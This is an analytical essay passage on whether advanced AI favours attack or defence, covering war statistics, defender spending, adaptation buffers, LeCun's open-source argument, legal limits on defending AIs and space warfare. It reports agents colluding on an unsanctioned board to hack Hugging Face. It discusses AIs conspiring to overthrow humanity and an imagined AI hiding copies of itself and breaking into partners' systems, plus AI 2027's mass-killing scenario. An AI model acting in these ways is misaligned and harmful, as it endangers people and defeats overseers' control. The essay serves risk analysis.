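The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that technology changes the offence-defence balance as much as either side of this argument supposes. The share of the world's people killed in war each year varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

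He suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold the territory it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. He argues that anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why.

Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offence and defence. Theorists expect easy attack to cause more wars but strong defence to cause longer ones, as in the First World War, so deaths could rise or fall with either. He suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is almost certain that the four most powerful groups 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. Territory is also an imperfect measure, since countries can grow by purchase and agreement, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana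 and Alaska.

Tabarrok's graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large swings look small. In a world of eight billion people, a rise from 1 to 10 deaths per 100,000 means 720,000 more deaths, and a rise from 10 to 100 means 7.2 million more. Both rises have the same height on a logarithmic graph. O'Keefe accepts both that the scale hides some of the instability and that the lack of a long-run trend is interesting.

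But he sees a trend in the worst wars. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000, but several did in each later century. One reader offered a different explanation, which O'Keefe called a good point. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. Wars may therefore have become larger and more synchronised without becoming deadlier for the countries that fight them.

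The absence of biological attacks is also weak evidence, because reading a genome is only a small part of making a weapon, and very rare events can become much more common before anyone notices. If better technology raised the expected rate from one attack in 200 years to one in 20, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the next 20 years.

Even if the balance is stable in the long run, a temporary advantage may let attackers do permanent damage. O'Keefe points out that states have often conquered or destroyed other societies, and the victims gained nothing from later improvements in defence. He adds that an AI attacking humans might not need to defend itself against the weapon it used. If it could function without breathable air or human labour, for example, it could poison the atmosphere at little risk to itself. Tabarrok's explanation for stability would not apply to that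 conflict.

### Spending until the risk is tolerable

Tabarrok has also proposed that defenders respond to better weapons by spending more. When accurate rifles let assassins shoot from half a kilometre away, American presidents' guards bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. Likewise, if $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carriers it expected to lose. Predictions that assume defences won't change therefore overstate the damage.

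A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose a successful attack would cost the defender L, the defender spends D on protection, and the chance of a successful attack is a/D, where a measures how powerful the attackers' technology is. The defender wants to minimise

total cost = D + L × a/D

The defender's best choice is to spend D = √(aL), which leaves a risk of √(a/L). If L is $10 billion and a is $1 million, the defender spends $100 million and accepts a 1% risk. If attackers' technology then becomes four times as powerful, the risk rises to 4% unless the defender spends more. The best choice is now to spend $200 million and accept a 2% risk. Keeping the risk at 1% would cost $400 million.

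Spending therefore offsets part of the change, and more of it if the defender has a fixed limit on the risk it will tolerate. Tabarrok claims only this much, calling the balance "somewhat self balancing". But the theory weakens his inference from stable death rates. If a defender has to spend four times as much to keep the same risk, the balance has shifted sharply towards attack, even though the number of successful attacks hasn't changed. The theory also assumes that defenders know about the new weapon and have the time and money to respond, which is usually true of a president's guards but often not of a small hospital.

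### The defences people remember

Examples of failed defences can mislead as much as long-run averages, because failures tend to get more attention than successes. The Maginot Line is famous because France fell, while the Alpine forts that stopped the Italians in the same war are much less well known. Isandlwana and the Gaza barrier are also famous largely because the defences failed. Flaws that are patched before anyone exploits them rarely make the news.

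Suppose 100 countries fortify their borders. Attackers leave 90 of them alone, attack ten and break through five. 95 of the 100 borders held, but someone who studies only the battles will conclude that fortifications fail half the time, and someone who reads only about the famous ones may conclude that they always fail. The 95% figure may overstate how well fortifications work, because some of the 90 countries may not have been attacked even without them.

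There is also a bias in the other direction, because a catastrophe that ended civilisation would leave nobody to compile the statistics. Six centuries of survival therefore can't rule out a substantial risk of one. Neither a list of failures nor a list of survivors gives the rate at which defences fail. The famous cases are more useful for learning how defences fail, such as by running out of supplies or leaving a gap.

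### Using the time before a capability spreads

Defenders who can't prepare for every threat might still prepare for capabilities AI has just gained. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely accessible an "adaptation buffer" (Cognitive Revolution interview, *Helen Toner*). Society would use that period to make itself harder to harm.

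The alternative is to stop dangerous AI from spreading at all, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls using buffers more realistic and less authoritarian. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them. Powerful chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, which is why Buterin's emergency pause would target them.

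*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. It recommends also reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Slowing the spread helps with this by giving people more time to adapt.

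The length of the buffer depends on what counts as wide access. Buterin's rule of thumb is that a capability takes five years to reach laptops, but an attacker can use it on rented computers long before that if somebody releases a suitable model for anyone to download. Anthropic said in May 2026 that other companies would soon match Mythos, which suggests a much shorter buffer for finding software flaws. The relevant lag is the time between the first model with a particular dangerous skill and the first freely available model with that skill, which may differ from the lag on general tests of ability.

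Some defences could be put in place during a short buffer period. Companies can often patch their own code within weeks, but open-source maintainers already have a long backlog. In biology, the time is better spent on filters, masks and monitoring than on vaccines for particular germs.

A buffer also helps only if defenders use it. WannaCry spread widely even though a patch was already available. Defenders lose time if a developer keeps a new capability secret, because they may first learn of it from an attack.

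Companies can lengthen the buffer by limiting who may use a model and training it to refuse dangerous requests. These restrictions are themselves a defence that faces many attempts. If a model has 100 million users, one in a million wants help with an attack, and each of those 100 people makes 100 attempts, a safeguard that stops 99.9% of the 10,000 attempts still lets about ten through. Testers who adapt their attacks to a particular safeguard generally get past it more often than fixed tests would suggest.

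A company can repair a safeguard after someone gets past it if it notices and still controls the model, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded or stolen. The buffer therefore ends as soon as a safeguard fails badly, a thief copies the model, or somebody releases an equally capable open model. Defenders should plan for a buffer shorter than the time open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

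## Whether defending AI systems would outmatch many hostile ones

When a model that can help attackers is free to download, everyone else can download it too. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects this to favour defence. In June 2023 he told the interviewer Rudyard Griffiths that good people will have more powerful AI than bad people because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". In January 2024 he told TIME that smarter, well-behaved AI systems would take down hostile ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

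The TIME interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download the same AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have the legal monopoly. This shows some order can survive when weapons are common. But American gun owners mostly act alone and can't copy themselves.

LeCun gave another reason for confidence in 2016, in a post he labelled as not really serious. He argued that if somebody built a hostile general-purpose AI, others could build a specialised one solely to destroy it. With equal computing power the specialist would win, because its opponent would also have to work on taking over the world. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, ignored this idea as a joke but objected to LeCun's talk of malevolent machines, because the usual fear is that an AI with a badly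 chosen goal does enormous harm as a side effect. If harm arises that way, some of the hostile systems may be ones that their owners count as defenders.

LeCun still supports open access. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that people greatly overstate the dangers of misuse, and compared restricting AI to restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

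Defending AI systems can win by outnumbering hostile ones only if they have more computing power than the attackers at the places under attack and don't all fail for the same reason. They must also be free to act and fast enough to affect the outcome, and the attackers must not be able to win outright with a single success.

### Copies and the computers that run them

The number of well-meaning people is a poor guide to the number of well-behaved AI systems, because one person can run many copies of a program. If a thousand honest people run one agent each, a criminal who breaks into enough computers to run 5,000 agents has five times as many as all of them combined.

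Adding computers is harder than copying software, which helps LeCun's case. Companies and governments own the largest data centres and wouldn't knowingly lend them to attackers. But they use most of that computing power for other work. Suppose honest owners run a million agents, assign 1% of them to defence, and spread those evenly over a thousand important targets. Each target then has ten guards. An attacker with only a thousand agents can send them all to one target and outnumber its guards a hundred to one. Under Lanchester's square law, each guard would have to be 10,000 times as effective as each attacking agent to hold them off. Numbers may matter less in computer security, since a program without flaws stops a thousand agents as easily as ten. Even so, LeCun's 2016 argument took account of the hostile AI's other work but not the defenders'.

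Hostile agents can also come from an organisation on the defending side. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work independently on a very hard cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for METR, which tests AI models. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of those later took part in the attack. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, also reports this.

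Those 700 agents were at most a few per cent of the total, and they were working on a hacking test, so the incident is weak evidence about agents doing ordinary jobs. But nobody outside OpenAI had to recruit them, and they would have counted as good AIs under LeCun's approach the day before the attack.

### One flaw in many defenders

If a thousand defending agents are copies of one model, a trick that fools one of them will probably fool them all. Using several different models makes it much less likely that every defender fails at once, but it also gives the attacker more models to try. An attacker with a 1% chance of fooling any one model has almost a 10% chance of fooling at least one of ten, if the models fail independently. Variety therefore helps a great deal when a single working defender can raise the alarm, but it does harm when the attacker only has to fool one defender to get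 in.

Attackers can practise on open models in private, but people can also modify these models, which may produce more variety. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski doubts that even hundreds of leading AI companies would produce real variety. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the companies would all train their models with similar methods on similar data, and that one model's output can end up in another's training data and make the two behave alike.

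A worse possibility is that the defenders join the attackers. Lukas Finnveden, in the same discussion, expects that several untrustworthy superintelligent systems would cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asks why none of them would side with people. He argues that one defector could expose all the others, and that people can make believable promises through courts and contracts, while the plotters are lying and breaking the law. Finnveden replies that people probably wouldn't offer a large share of the world's future resources, and that once the systems were capable enough, people couldn't tell which system's accusations were true. Thane Ruthenis thinks people couldn't enforce any deal with a superintelligence.

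Davidson's idea seems most promising for systems not far above human ability, where an accuser could still point to evidence that people understand, such as records of another system trying to copy itself off its developer's computers. It gets weaker as systems improve, which is when people would need it most.

### What the law lets defenders do

A defender that finds a hostile AI on someone else's computer may have no legal right to act against it. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that this could be a serious handicap. A hostile AI can copy itself onto any server it hacks, spend stolen money and manipulate people, while an AI that obeys its owners has to stay within the law because its owners are liable for what it does. Barten and Martin describe five legal forms that a defending AI could take.

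| Form | Where it could act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | On its clients' systems | Has few legal options anywhere else |
| Police | Within its own country | Has to wait until somebody breaks the law |
| Army | Abroad | Usually can't act against its own country's citizens, and may start a war |
| Security service | At home or abroad, in secret | May cause a conflict if anyone finds out |
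| Sovereign, which takes over the functions of a state | Wherever the constitution allows | People may not accept it, and it would be very dangerous if it were untrustworthy |

Whether defenders can act also depends on the consent of the hostile AI's owner. An owner who has lost control of a system will probably welcome help. But some owners may want their AI to take over, and others may not believe it is a threat. In those cases perhaps only the police could step in, and only after a crime. If an AI could gain power entirely by legal means, such as persuasion, no defender bound by the law could stop it.

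Even a short wait for permission could let a hostile program spread widely. If it doubled its number of copies every hour, one copy would become almost 17 million in a day, provided it could find enough computers.

Barten and Martin acknowledge that the law also gives defenders advantages. Defenders may have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. A data centre will often disconnect a customer when the police ask, whereas an attacker would have to trick or hack the data centre to get the same result. Governments could also authorise certain responses in advance, and companies could agree by contract to let a defender disconnect their machines. Barten and Martin warn that looser rules for defensive AI would create their own risks. Still, the delay looks fixable within one country. It is much harder to fix when the hostile AI runs in a country that refuses to help.

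### When one success is enough

After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in 1984, the IRA told the British government that it needed to be lucky only once, while its targets would have to be lucky always. Barten and Martin make a similar claim about AI, which they call the single domain theorem. If winning in one domain, such as biology or computer security, is enough for a takeover, an attacker that wins there defeats the whole defence, even if the defence holds in every other domain.

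This is true almost by definition, but it is still unclear which domains are decisive. Emptying a bank's accounts does great damage but doesn't give anyone control of the world, whereas releasing a sufficiently deadly pathogen might. Barten and Martin judge that attack currently has a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security, and that the balance elsewhere is unclear or depends on circumstances. They describe these estimates as speculative.

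The theorem also limits what layered defences can achieve, because each additional decisive domain gives the attacker another way to win. If defenders have a 95% chance of holding each of five such domains, they have only a 77% chance of holding all five. Doubling the strength of one, such as computer security, would not improve their chances in the other four.

Barten and Martin still favour layered defences, and illustrate them with a story about an imaginary logistics AI. It passes its safety tests, then hides copies of itself in neighbouring systems and breaks into the controls of its partners' warehouses. Security software run by another organisation detects the unusual traffic, separate monitors detect the computing power going into the copies, and people disconnect the system before it can do more. The defenders are lucky that the AI breaks into other companies' equipment, which leaves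 evidence and gives them grounds to act. If it had used only the access it already had, there would have been less to detect and perhaps no legal reason to intervene.

Seth Herd, commenting on their post, thinks such defences would work against AI of roughly human ability but not against a superintelligence that could invent new strategies and technologies. He calls them a stopgap that might improve safety for months or years.

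### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI. In one of its endings, the leading systems combine into a single AI that the US government trusts. In 2030 that AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, kills most people within hours and hunts down the survivors with drones.

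In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's rapid AI progress for the sake of argument but doubts that killing everyone would be as easy as it suggests. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029 in the scenario. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

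He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, that immediate testing and isolation could cut it to a third of that, and that generally boosting people's immune systems could reduce it by another third. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold, and he gives a range of about 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. One case of measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one or fewer, so the outbreak would shrink or at least stop growing. With a tenfold reduction, each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others and measles would keep spreading. The claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, and only if almost everyone has the protection.

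Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory for humanity, but he argues that a good chance of partially failing might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position. He says his defences work only if the hostile AI doesn't control all the local authorities that run physical security, can't hack every defence at once, and doesn't persuade people that they have no need to defend themselves.

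On hacking, he expects software developers eventually to find all the serious flaws in critical code before they release it. Part of his evidence, a chart of falling error rates compiled by an AI research tool, is weak. His better argument is that if 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce secure code, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario supposes. That makes secure code plausible, but it doesn't show that every power station would have it in time. On persuasion, he wants people to have AI systems on their own devices that are loyal to them and can warn them of manipulation. At first it might be enough for politicians, officials and engineers to have them.

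Kokotajlo concedes that events will probably be messier than the scenario, and that slower progress would leave more room for defence. His main objection is that the second-strongest AI may not be on humanity's side. In his view, by 2028 the leading companies would have absorbed or crushed their rivals, and any that remained would have been racing too hard to make their own systems trustworthy. People would then be asking an AI to design defences against itself. It could work hard on many protective projects but do poorly on the few that would stop it.

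Davidson suggests that a company could test for this by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defences, asking human experts for their own fifty, and treating any good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that a missing idea would alarm enough people. He points out that OpenAI could be doing far more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, yet nobody treats its failure to do so as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what it should be doing.

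They also disagree about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo fears that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, while Davidson thinks six months matters little if factories and equipment take years to build. The answer depends on the type of growth, as Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If every AI's capability grows exponentially, the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If growth itself speeds up, the ratio widens. Suppose capability at time t is

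C(t) = 1 / (T − t)

where T is a date at which it would become unlimited. A company six months ahead is 11% more capable when its follower has sixty months to go before reaching that point. When the follower has seven months to go, the leader has one, and is seven times as capable. A sudden breakthrough could widen the gap even more.

Surviving an attack may not be enough either. Kokotajlo says that even if France's power grid resisted every hack, the country would still have to defeat an enormous army of robots. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that defences would exist in time, because people seldom build them beforehand. He asks why nobody had already made an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged.

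Buterin's case is strongest for protection that people can build and check without help from the leading AI. A filter installed in 2027 still works if a superintelligence becomes hostile in 2030, and an AI built after the filter cannot have sabotaged its design. His case is weakest where he relies on a slightly less capable AI that is certain to be loyal, because he gives little reason to expect that one will exist.

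### Many powers or one

Even where attacks could succeed, powerful states and companies might leave one another alone because attacking doesn't pay. An argument to this effect appeared in 2026. Suppose an attacker gains G if nobody identifies it and loses C if somebody does, and that this happens with probability d. Attacking pays on average only if

d < G / (G + C)

If the gain is 10 and the punishment is a loss of 90, a 10% chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. If the punishment is a loss of only 10, the defenders need a 50% chance of detection. A group of powers can therefore compensate for weak defences with better monitoring or harsher penalties.

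Large attacks may also be easier to detect. Security specialists sometimes call this the attacker's dilemma, because an intruder has to stay hidden at every step while the defenders need to notice only once. If each step carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, a one-step attack goes unnoticed 95% of the time, but a sixty-step attack only about 5% of the time. Participants can also reveal a plot, as Edward Snowden revealed secret American surveillance.

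Deterrence requires that someone survives to punish the attacker and that the attacker cares about being punished. An AI might keep copies of itself where its rivals couldn't reach them, which would make C small. An AI whose developers plan to replace it has even less to lose. Barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that such a system might act as soon as it had any chance of winning. If C is zero, attacking is worthwhile unless detection is certain. The number of powers also matters, because even a small yearly chance that each one launches an undeterrable attack adds up quickly across many powers.

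People who expect AI to create cheap weapons that nobody can stop draw the opposite conclusion. If even one such weapon exists, they argue, spreading advanced AI widely will eventually give it to someone who uses it. Good defences against every other weapon wouldn't help, and mutual deterrence becomes less reliable as more parties join. So they think a central authority, perhaps the United States and China acting together, would have to get advanced AI first and prevent everyone else from building dangerous versions. This resembles the policing that Bostrom's vulnerable world seems to require. Some who hold this view think ordinary people could still live very well, because AI would make goods so cheap that a few generous rulers could provide for everyone.

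The argument is valid if such a weapon exists, but nobody has shown that one will. Defence costs don't necessarily grow exponentially with the number of threats, although the argument's supporters sometimes say they must. A respirator that works against one airborne germ, for example, also works against others. And hoping that rulers will be generous is a weak reason to give anyone permanent control.

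Concentrating power also makes a single failure decisive. Buterin argues that if one dominant AI were built and turned out to be untrustworthy, nobody would have the means to resist it. Kokotajlo agrees that a single dominant AI is dangerous, but believes that attack generally beats defence with AI. He wants governments to regulate advanced AI together, somewhat as the UN Security Council works. Noah Weinberger, who studies political science, replied that the council's five permanent members can each veto its decisions, so a binding treaty would need the consent of the countries racing hardest. An arrangement like Kokotajlo's would be less dangerous than one ruler but slower to stop an attack.

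### Defence in space

Most of these arguments assume that defenders can watch every place where an attacker might build up strength. This is doubtful in space, because the companies, police forces and armies that control defending AI systems may have no mandate to expand beyond Earth, while a hostile AI that escaped there could use any resources it found. It might eventually build a laser with a beam wider than the Earth, or push a large asteroid towards the planet.

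An AI that collected a millionth of the Sun's light would have roughly 2,200 times as much solar energy as the whole Earth receives, because Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion. This suggests that defenders must, at a minimum, control enough resources to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the rest. Holding the Earth alone wouldn't be enough for long if factories in space could make more factories. If such factories doubled in number every year, a defender that started five years late would have one for every 32 of the attacker's until one side ran out of material.

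However, large structures in space are fragile. A laser of that size would probably be thin and hard to hide, and a defender on Earth might wreck it with a projectile that cost far less. That favours Earth early on, while the attacker is still small and nearby. The attacker could build farther out, where observers are less likely to see it, but this would take longer. The outcome may depend mainly on whether anyone is watching the rest of the solar system and can act on what they find. Maintaining that ability is much cheaper than settling the solar system first.

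The attacker's objective matters even more between stars. A one-kilogram object moving at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tons of TNT. If somebody launched it from ten light years away, the light from the launch would arrive only about thirteen months before the object. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to 37 days. A defender who knew the object's path could put dust in its way, since at 90% of the speed of light a milligram of dust would strike it with the energy of 28 tons of TNT. But the defender would have to spot a very small object in time, and it could come from any direction, so destroying a settled system might be fairly easy.

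Conquering a defended star system looks much harder. An invading force has to slow down before it arrives, which takes a great deal of energy and makes it easier to see. It also has to bring everything it needs across light years, while the defenders have the output of a whole star. If conquest therefore took a hundred times the resources of defence, no system could conquer a neighbour with resources equal to its own. But an attacker that had already settled two hundred empty systems would have enough resources to do it, if it could make its forces arrive together.
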